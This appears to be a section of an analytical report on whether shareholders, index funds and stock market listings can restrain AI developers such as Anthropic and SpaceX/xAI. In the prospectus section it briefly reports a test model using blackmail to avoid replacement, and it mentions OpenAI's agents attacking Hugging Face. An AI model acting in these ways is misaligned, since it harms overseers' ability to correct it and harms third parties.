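A company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal from the ballot used to ask the SEC's staff to confirm that the staff would not object. In November 2025, the staff said they would stop answering most such requests for the 2026 proxy season. Glass Lewis illustrates the effect with Amazon, which tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. The staff agreed that Amazon could exclude five, sponsors withdrew three, and four reached the ballot. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

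Microsoft had already left a shareholder proposal off its ballot without the staff's assent in 2025, according to *Shareholder Setback* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025). The proposal, from John Chevedden, a frequent sponsor of such proposals, asked for an independent chairman. Microsoft said it had arrived late, which Chevedden denied, and the staff had not replied before a government shutdown began. A proposal to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive is on Microsoft's ballot for December 2026.

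Across the market, shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 in 2025, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). About 7% of those that went to a vote won a majority. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for all proposals rose to 27.9%, based on data from Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes. That rise need not mean that investors have become more demanding, since fewer weak proposals may have reached the ballot. Proposals about corporate governance still did much better than environmental and social ones, according to *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (Cooley, 2026).

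An older rule makes it hard to build support gradually at founder-controlled companies. A company may exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on in the past five years if its latest support was below 5% after one vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. These percentages include founders' votes, so at Alphabet's 2026 turnout, a proposal that all Class B holders opposed would need about 46% of the other votes to reach 15%, and about 77% to reach 25%.

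Alphabet's shareholders have voted twice on the training data proposal, which won an estimated 37.6% of outside votes in 2026 but only 12.2% overall. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that it will be eligible again in 2027, but under these thresholds Alphabet could exclude it. Meta could also exclude its version. Microsoft's human rights proposal won 26%, enough to pass the highest threshold, because Microsoft has no founder with a large block of votes.

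The rules may become stricter still. In September 2026, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, proposed ending the agency's oversight of shareholder proposals and leaving the matter to the states. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reports that Microsoft has agreed to apply the existing ownership requirements for another year, under a deal with Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, the group behind the training data proposals. Small shareholders will therefore still be able to submit proposals for Microsoft's ballot in 2027, while other companies may stop accepting them.

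### What a large manager may say in private

Large investors can also talk to directors privately, but another SEC rule discourages them from pushing hard. An investor with more than 5% of a company's voting shares must disclose its stake. A passive investor can file the short Schedule 13G, while one that tries to influence control of the company must file the more demanding Schedule 13D. For a manager with large stakes in hundreds of companies, switching to Schedule 13D would be expensive.

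In February 2025, the SEC's staff said that an investor could lose the right to file the short form if it pressed a company to adopt a specific policy, for instance by making its votes for directors conditional on the change. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they worked out what the guidance meant.

BlackRock can still tell Amazon's directors that it worries about AI accidents and explain how it votes. But if it said it would vote against them unless Amazon required outside safety tests at Anthropic, it might have to file the longer form. State Street would not face that problem at Amazon because it owns less than 5% of the company, but it also has fewer votes.

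### What restraint is worth to the manager

The gains from successful stewardship go to the fund's investors, and the manager receives only a tiny part through its fees. A large S&P 500 fund may charge 0.03% a year. In the original Lab A example, a whole-market owner with 10% of every company expected to lose $5 billion if the lab sped up. If a manager ran that portfolio at 0.03% and prevented the loss, its fees would be $1.5 million a year higher than if the loss had happened, enough to pay a few analysts.

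The manager would pay for the whole campaign, while competing funds that track the same index would gain just as much for their investors at no cost, so the manager couldn't advertise better performance. It might also lose business, because the companies it opposes choose who manages their employees' retirement savings.

Large managers can still care about how companies are run. Voting takes very little effort once a manager has a general policy, which may be why so many outside shareholders supported equal voting rights at Alphabet. Restraining an AI lab would require technical knowledge and repeated pressure on unwilling directors. General rules about share classes and directors fit much better with what an index manager is paid to do.

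### How much of the market now depends on AI

Even a manager with larger incentives and more votes might not want a slower race, because its funds may have much to gain from AI. As mentioned earlier, Marta Khomyn estimated that about 44% of an S&P 500 fund's value depends on AI's success, though the figure varies with which companies one counts and how much of each company's value one attributes to AI. A global index fund depends on AI somewhat less because it holds more companies from outside the United States. If American companies make up about three-fifths of the fund and Khomyn's figure applies to them, their AI-dependent value alone is about a quarter of the fund, and foreign chip makers such as TSMC would add to that.

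If a long slowdown reduced the value of everything AI-dependent by 10%, the S&P 500 fund would lose 4.4% and the global fund about 2.6%. A large part of the market outside the labs now consists of companies that sell to the labs, invest in them or hope to profit from their models. Whole-market investors therefore no longer face the choice that the portfolio argument originally assumed, between a small loss at a few labs and a large danger to everything else.

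An index fund also benefits from AI spending that an Amazon shareholder might call wasteful. Suppose Amazon spends $10 billion on chips that turn out to be useless, and the chips cost their maker $3 billion to produce. Someone who owned only Amazon stock would bear their share of the $10 billion loss. Someone who owned the same fraction of both companies would also share in the chip maker's $7 billion profit, which would offset most of that loss.

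Some shareholders object to the spending. For Amazon's 2027 meeting, SOC Investment Group (2026), which works with union pension funds, has proposed a report on the returns from Amazon's data centres, its own models and its investments in AI labs. It points out that Amazon's capital spending will reach about $220 billion in 2026, and that over the past twelve months the company spent $42 billion more in cash than its operations brought in. Amazon's shares fell 7% after its third-quarter results, which showed spending nearly $19 billion above analysts' estimates.

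This proposal could slow AI investment more than anything in the earlier table, because it covers the money going into labs and data centres. But it is about whether that spending will be profitable, and a favourable answer would be a reason to spend more.

### Does a larger stake in AI also mean more to lose?

Defenders of the portfolio argument can correctly reply that a market so dependent on AI would also suffer more from a crash or an accident. But investors in that market also gain more from the race, so they wouldn't necessarily want more restraint.

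Suppose racing makes AI-dependent holdings worth 5% more but adds some chance of an accident that destroys half their value and 10% of the value of everything else.

| Part of the portfolio that depends on AI | Gain from racing | Loss in an accident | Added risk at which the investor breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 14% | 3.6% |
| 26% (global index) | 1.3% | 20% | 6.4% |
| 44% (S&P 500) | 2.2% | 28% | 8.0% |
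| 100% | 5.0% | 50% | 10% |

An investor in the S&P 500 would lose twice as much in an accident as one with a tenth of their money in AI, yet would accept more than twice the risk. If *w* is the part that depends on AI, *g* the gain, and *a* and *r* the fractions of AI and other holdings that an accident destroys, the break-even probability is

p = wg / (wa + (1 − w)r)

A larger *w* raises this probability whenever *r* is above zero. If an accident would not harm the rest of the economy, *r* is zero and the probability is *g*/*a*, or 10% here, whatever the investor's stake in AI.

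The formula gives equal weight to a dollar lost and a dollar gained, which many savers would not. With the logarithmic utility used earlier for founders, investors accept less risk in every row. If an accident ruins only AI companies, such an investor becomes slightly more cautious as their stake in AI grows, with the break-even risk falling from about 9.8% with a tenth of the portfolio in AI to 9.0% with 44%. The reply is therefore strongest for investors who fear large losses and for accidents confined to the AI industry. If the accident also damages other companies, the S&P 500 investor still accepts more risk than the one with a tenth in AI.

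A stock market crash could also happen without any accident, if companies build more data centres than their customers will pay for. Index investors have a reason to want less construction, especially if it would make a later crash deeper. The overinvestment found in the Bank for International Settlements paper supports that worry. But a company could calm its shareholders by building fewer data centres and still release its next model without proper testing.

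## Whether stock market listings bring effective oversight by diversified investors

Before 2026, an index fund could own part of xAI or Anthropic only through other companies that had invested in them. A listing lets the fund hold the developer's shares directly, and these come with legal rights, published accounts and usually votes. Some people expect broader ownership to make developers more careful, but others expect stock market investors to demand faster growth every quarter.

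### Two listings and a third in preparation

SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026 by selling shares at $135 each, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026). The price reached $225.64 within days, then fell by more than a fifth. The listing left Musk with 85.1% of the votes, up from about 79% before SpaceX merged with xAI. In October, Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reported that SpaceX's board had formed a committee to consider merging with Tesla, Musk's car company. Tesla is already in the S&P 500, so a merger could bring xAI into many more index funds, depending on how it was structured.

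Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares first traded at $111.50, but by 24 November they had fallen 26.5% from that price, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Is Headed for the Nasdaq-100* (2026). This left them slightly below the offering price.

On 8 June, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing, but said it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said a little more cautiously that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

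### How a listed lab reaches index funds

Index providers decide which companies belong in an index, and the funds that track it must buy their shares. In 2026 two providers changed their rules so that very large newly listed companies could enter sooner. Nasdaq cut the minimum wait for the Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest non-financial companies on its exchange, from three months to 15 trading days. FTSE Russell cut its wait to five trading days. The table shows the position on 1 December 2026.

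| Index | Main conditions for a very large new company | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell 1000 | Five trading days | Joined about a week after listing | Possible after trading on 11 December |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days and a place among the 40 largest members | Joined within a month | Expected on 21 December |
| S&P 500 | 12 months of trading, a profit, and at least 10% of shares tradable | June 2027 at the earliest | November 2027 at the earliest |

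The Anthropic dates come from Wang (2026), *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*, and neither provider had confirmed them. Anthropic is joining global indices, and so the funds that track them, sooner. MSCI added it to its main worldwide indices at the close of trading on 30 November, and FTSE Russell will do the same on 21 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*.

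The S&P 500 matters most because more than $20 trillion follows it, compared with $1.4 trillion for the Nasdaq-100, according to CNA's *Why SpaceX faces a longer wait to join S&P 500* (2026). The index's provider considered relaxing its entry rules for giant companies but decided against it in June. The Straits Times' *SpaceX, other mega IPOs denied fast index entry by S&P* (2026) reports that investors who opposed a change said funds would have to buy shares before the market had settled on a reliable price. Supporters replied that an index should include companies this large because they are already part of the market that investors own.

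Both companies may stay out of the S&P 500 for longer than a year because it requires a profit in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. According to Lipschultz and Hajric in *SpaceX, other mega IPOs may have to wait years*, SpaceX lost $4.94 billion in 2025, and one research firm doesn't expect it to make an annual profit until 2027, which could delay its entry until 2028. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.75 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that loss came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar financing, so its results could improve quickly now that some of those notes have become shares.

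Even after a new company joins an index, index funds buy less of it than its total value would suggest, because most indices weight companies by the value of their tradable shares (the free float). J.P. Morgan estimated in May that SpaceX would make up about 0.15% of the S&P 500 if it were worth $2 trillion and 5% of its shares were tradable. If all its shares were tradable, its weight would be around 3%.

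Anthropic's free float will grow as lock-ups, which stop existing holders from selling for a set time after a listing, end in stages. Under the final prospectus, some staff could sell on the first day, four more releases follow by 2 February 2027, and most of the founders' shares stay locked until after third-quarter results in late 2027. Including the shares sold in the offering, up to about 21% of Anthropic's stock could be tradable by 2 February and more than half by 17 May. Index funds will have to buy more as their target weight for Anthropic rises, so venture funds and employees will in effect be selling part of the company to diversified savers.

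The large managers' first quarterly filings to cover Anthropic are due in February 2027 and will show what they held on 31 December. Until then, only estimates of demand are available. The research firm Intropic expected index funds to buy the equivalent of 29% of the shares in the offering, which Anthropic then planned at 825 million shares. That would be about 1.8% of the company and 1.6% of the general vote. J.P. Morgan expects Nasdaq-100 funds alone to buy about $12.7 billion of the stock, according to CNA's *Anthropic seen joining Nasdaq 100 in annual reshuffle, J.P. Morgan says*. Even purchases this large would give diversified owners little influence, because the founders cast 61% of the general vote.

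### What public shareholders can do

Shareholders' rights depend partly on the state where a company is incorporated. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, while Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware.

| Action | SpaceX (Texas) | Anthropic (Delaware) |
|---|---|---|
| Elect directors | Musk can outvote everyone else | The founders can outvote everyone else on three seats, and the trust fills four |
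| Sue on the company's behalf | Company may require up to 3% of the stock, worth $53bn at listing | No minimum holding |
| Sue as a group for investors' losses | Bylaws forbid it | Delaware restricts bylaws that keep claims out of its courts |
| Enforce a public purpose | No such purpose | Holders with $2m of shares can sue |
| Sell | Yes, once any lock-up ends | Yes, once any lock-up ends |

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, and shareholders cannot remove him from either post without his vote. Both companies are "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, so SpaceX does not need an independent committee to set his pay.

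Public investors in Anthropic can't yet submit a proposal for its ballot. Federal rules require at least a year's ownership, even for someone with $25,000 of shares, so people who bought at the listing must wait until November 2027. By then the SEC may have stopped overseeing such proposals. Before SpaceX's listing, SOC Investment Group complained that the company's ownership thresholds for proposals were too high.

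The two companies differ most on lawsuits. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. J.P. Morgan's estimates imply that funds tracking the Russell 1000 and Nasdaq-100 would together buy about $8.3 billion of SpaceX shares, less than a sixth of the $53 billion threshold.

In 2021, pension funds from New York and Colorado won a $237.5 million settlement over Boeing's oversight of aircraft safety, after two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety. The plaintiffs were diversified investors, and their lawsuit changed how a dangerous company was run. But they sued only after the crashes, and over the damage to Boeing rather than to their other holdings.

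SpaceX's bylaws also prevent investors from joining together to recover their own losses. National Law Review's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* explains that most disputes must go to the Texas Business Court. Claims outside that court's jurisdiction, including many federal fraud claims, go to private arbitration in Houston. Either way, each shareholder must bring a separate claim, although SpaceX may combine claims. A shareholder who lost $5,000 would rarely find it worth suing alone.

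The SEC made mandatory arbitration clauses easier to adopt in September 2025, when it stopped treating them as a reason to hold up a listing. Courts have not yet ruled on SpaceX's clause. Lawyers cited in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) said it would certainly be challenged and could leave SpaceX facing an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

Anthropic's shareholders, unlike SpaceX's, have a right to sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. Delaware gives this right to holders of 2% of a listed public benefit corporation, or of $2 million of its shares if that is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so a modest pension fund or a wealthy individual could bring a case. OpenAI's shareholders would have the same right if it listed in its present form.

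Winning such a lawsuit would be much harder than filing one. The law protects a director's decision if the director was informed, had no personal interest in the matter, and chose something a person of sound judgment could have approved. Members of the public whom the company harms cannot bring one unless they own enough shares. Anthropic can also decide for itself how to measure its benefit to society, as experts point out in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The listed companies with Anthropic's legal status, such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker, have been far smaller, so there is little precedent for a dispute over a dangerous product worth billions.

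Shareholders in either state can ask to inspect company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Texas also requires them to have owned shares for six months or to hold a 5% stake. Recent changes in both states have largely limited these requests to formal documents. At Anthropic, those documents could include safety reports that directors received before a decision, though the company could insist that the shareholder keep them confidential.

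Selling is the easiest response for an active investor, but an index fund can't sell while the company stays in its index. Even heavy selling wouldn't change who controls the company. It would hurt Anthropic mostly by making the shares it gives staff less attractive, since Anthropic has no immediate need to raise more money.

### What a prospectus adds

About 94 of the 400 pages in Anthropic's prospectus covered risks, according to Mint. Some of these risks were already known from tests Anthropic published in 2025, in which a model used blackmail to avoid replacement. Other information appears to have been new. Anthropic told investors that an AI catastrophe might cause more harm than the company could insure against. It also disclosed the full scale of its computing commitments and most of what critics had wanted to know about its trust.

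A company has more reason to be accurate in a prospectus than in a blog post. If a prospectus misstates or leaves out something important, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them or that they relied on the statement. This liability also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, which makes it hard to tell which ones worry them most. SpaceX's ban on group lawsuits weakens the incentive to be accurate, because each buyer would have to sue separately.

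People with more power than shareholders can also read the filing. Lina Khan, who opened the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into cloud companies' deals with labs as its chair, said after the filing that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had feared, Lichtenberg reports. Legislators, insurers and journalists can use the same information. Outsiders know much less about OpenAI. When it filed its confidential paperwork, it had not published its revenue or said when it expected to make a profit.

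Securities law is meant to protect investors, so it requires companies to disclose what matters to the value of their own shares. A listed company must report a serious cyberattack on its systems within four business days of deciding that the attack is important to investors. That rule would cover the theft of Anthropic's most valuable model, but it would not clearly cover an attack by Anthropic's own agents on someone else, like the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July, if the cost to Anthropic was small. A diversified shareholder who also held shares in the victim would want to know about both kinds of incident.

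Disclosure also does little if investors read about a problem and buy anyway. SpaceX described its restrictions on lawsuits in its prospectus, and its shares rose 19% on the first day of trading. MSCI, which also rates companies on environmental, social and governance matters, gave SpaceX its lowest overall rating, but the rating does not stop ordinary index funds from buying the shares.

### Pressure from the stock market

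The best-known study of innovation after a listing is Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). It compares American companies that completed a listing with others that filed to list and then withdrew. Simply comparing listed and private companies would mislead, because companies may choose to list just as their research is maturing. To separate the effect of listing from the companies' own prospects, Bernstein used the movement of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing, because a falling market leads some companies to withdraw for reasons that have little to do with their research.

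Listed companies produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but later patents cited theirs roughly 40% less, which suggests that the inventions were less original. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed did less original work. The companies also acquired more technology by buying other firms.

If the same happened at a lab, a listing might slow the search for new kinds of AI while pushing the lab to sell what it already had. That could make the race less dangerous. But safety research is long-term work with uncertain returns, and a company under pressure might cut it first. Patent citations don't show which effect would be larger, because they measure originality rather than speed or danger. The companies Bernstein studied also listed between the 1980s and early 2000s, and most were tiny compared with Anthropic.

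Founder control probably weakens the effect. Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers turn away from original research partly because they fear being dismissed. Musk holds both posts at SpaceX. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela chairs the board. Outside shareholders cannot dismiss any of the three over a disappointing quarter.

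A founder can still care about the share price. SpaceX has granted Musk 300 million shares that he will receive only if the company reaches certain market values and builds data centres in space with 100 terawatts of computing power. National Law Review describes the award as a replacement for one he held at xAI. The award gives him a large financial incentive to expand computing, even without pressure from public shareholders.

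Anthropic's lock-ups temporarily create similar pressure. Up to 1.7 billion shares can be sold after its 2026 annual results. If Anthropic announced a long pause shortly before then and the price fell 10% from $83, the holders of those shares would lose about $14 billion. Many of them work at the company, and OpenAI's staff have shown that employees can influence a board without having votes.

The wish to join the S&P 500 could push the other way, because the index's entry rule rewards quarterly profits. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit in the second. In the first half of the year it spent almost $3 billion a quarter on computing for training, research and internal work. Cutting that by a fifth would have removed the loss if Anthropic could have avoided paying for the unused capacity. The rule can therefore discourage the spending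 that drives the race, although a lab could also reach a profit by releasing products sooner.

Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for putting its mission before profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some might pay less because of its public benefit status, but the shares sold for more than the planned range of $70 to $78. Buyers may have admired the mission or assumed that it would never cost them much. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will ask investors for patience in its first years on the market while it spends billions. Investors are more likely to tolerate spending on growth than a decision not to release a profitable model.

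Meta is the closest precedent for a founder-controlled technology company under long public scrutiny. Despite years of shareholder campaigns, it agreed to its child safety settlement only after governments and courts intervened. Meta is only one company, and the harm was of a different kind, but its case suggests that both predictions overstate the role of public shareholders. A listing gives these shareholders more information, and they can go to court in serious cases, at least in Delaware. Pressure for growth is more likely to come from staff, early investors and the founders' own plans than from the votes of outside shareholders.

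### Bostrom's plan for worldwide ownership

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives listings a larger role in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He proposes that companies develop AGI under close government regulation, and that people, pension funds and governments everywhere be able to buy their shares. He compares this with two public alternatives, a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and an international laboratory like CERN. His model could work sooner than either because corporate law and stock markets already exist. It also would not need huge public budgets, and the labs' current leaders and investors would be less likely to resist it.

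In Bostrom's view, the company and its home government would each have something like a veto, because a project could go ahead only if both wanted it to. Wide ownership would mainly spread the gains, but it could also reduce rivalry. In the race model that Bostrom built with Armstrong and Shulman, teams take fewer risks when losing would harm them less. A country whose pension funds owned part of the leading lab would lose less if that lab won.

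Critics have objected on several grounds:

- The plan gives founders and early investors vast fortunes, and perhaps lasting power, for starting a race that endangers everyone. Bostrom answers that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily, but he is reluctant to take wealth retrospectively from people who followed the existing rules.
- Buying shares could give labs more money to race with. Supporters suggest that governments buy only from existing shareholders, so that no cash reaches the lab.
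- Insiders could divert a company's wealth to themselves. Bostrom replies that officials and heads of charities also misuse their positions, so critics would have to show that companies are worse.
- Nobody should build such systems at all, whoever owns them. Wider ownership could make that position harder to win, since more people would lose money from a ban.

Anthropic's listing shows that ordinary markets already partly do what the plan proposes. The public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and parts of the European Union could buy shares in the offering, and global index funds are now spreading ownership further. But nearly all the shares in the offering were new, so about $79 billion of the buyers' money went to Anthropic, before fees. Index funds that buy on the market don't fund the company directly, though their demand can raise the price at which it sells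 shares later. People who bought in November also missed most of the rise in the company's value so far.

Bostrom's plan relies on regulation, not shareholders, to restrain developers. A harder test of the plan is whether the government would use its veto to favour caution. Anthropic warned investors that in early 2026 the US Department of War had suggested it might use emergency production powers to make the company remove limits on its models covering autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The company wanted to keep those limits, and foreign shareholders had no say in the dispute.

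### Changes that would give outside shareholders more influence

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Outside shareholders cannot under the present rules. Three changes to their voting rights would help, though each has a serious drawback.

The most familiar proposal is Bebchuk and Kastiel's expiry date for founders' special votes. The Council of Institutional Investors also supports one, and the proposed limits range from seven to fifteen years after listing. For Anthropic, the earliest of those dates would be November 2033. That may be too late to matter, since the takeoff in Gan's main racing case lasts only 18 months. If the date were earlier, the shareholders who took over might want faster AI development, as discussed in connection with founder control.

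Companies could also give holders of non-voting shares a vote on safety. At Alphabet, counting the class C shares would reduce Page and Brin's share of the vote from about 52% to roughly 38%, so index funds and other outside investors could outvote them if they agreed. At Anthropic, the same change would give votes to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and other suppliers, and Google would gain a say over when its rival releases a model. It would not affect the result unless Anthropic also changed the founders' Class F share, which always keeps 50.1% of the general vote.

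Shareholders could sensibly vote once a year on a clear safety policy, such as whether outside evaluators must test every major model. A vote on a particular release would take weeks to arrange, and shareholders could not judge the release without learning details that would also help competitors and criminals.

Board seats would be more useful to outside shareholders than an annual vote, because directors can see internal results before the public does. One way to provide them is cumulative voting, in which each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and its owner may give all of them to one candidate. A group is sure to win one of *n* seats if it holds more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes. Three of Anthropic's seats are open to a general vote, so a group would need more than 25%, and shareholders other than the founders have about 39%. At SpaceX, the 14.9% that Musk doesn't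 control would guarantee a seat only if at least six were up for election together.

A director chosen this way would still be one of seven on Anthropic's board, and would owe a duty to the company rather than to its shareholders' other investments. Confidentiality would stop the director from telling those shareholders what the board had learned. The shareholders would also have to agree on a candidate. Many of Anthropic's voting shares belong to staff and to investment firms that invested because they expected rapid growth, so the first director they chose might well argue for moving faster.
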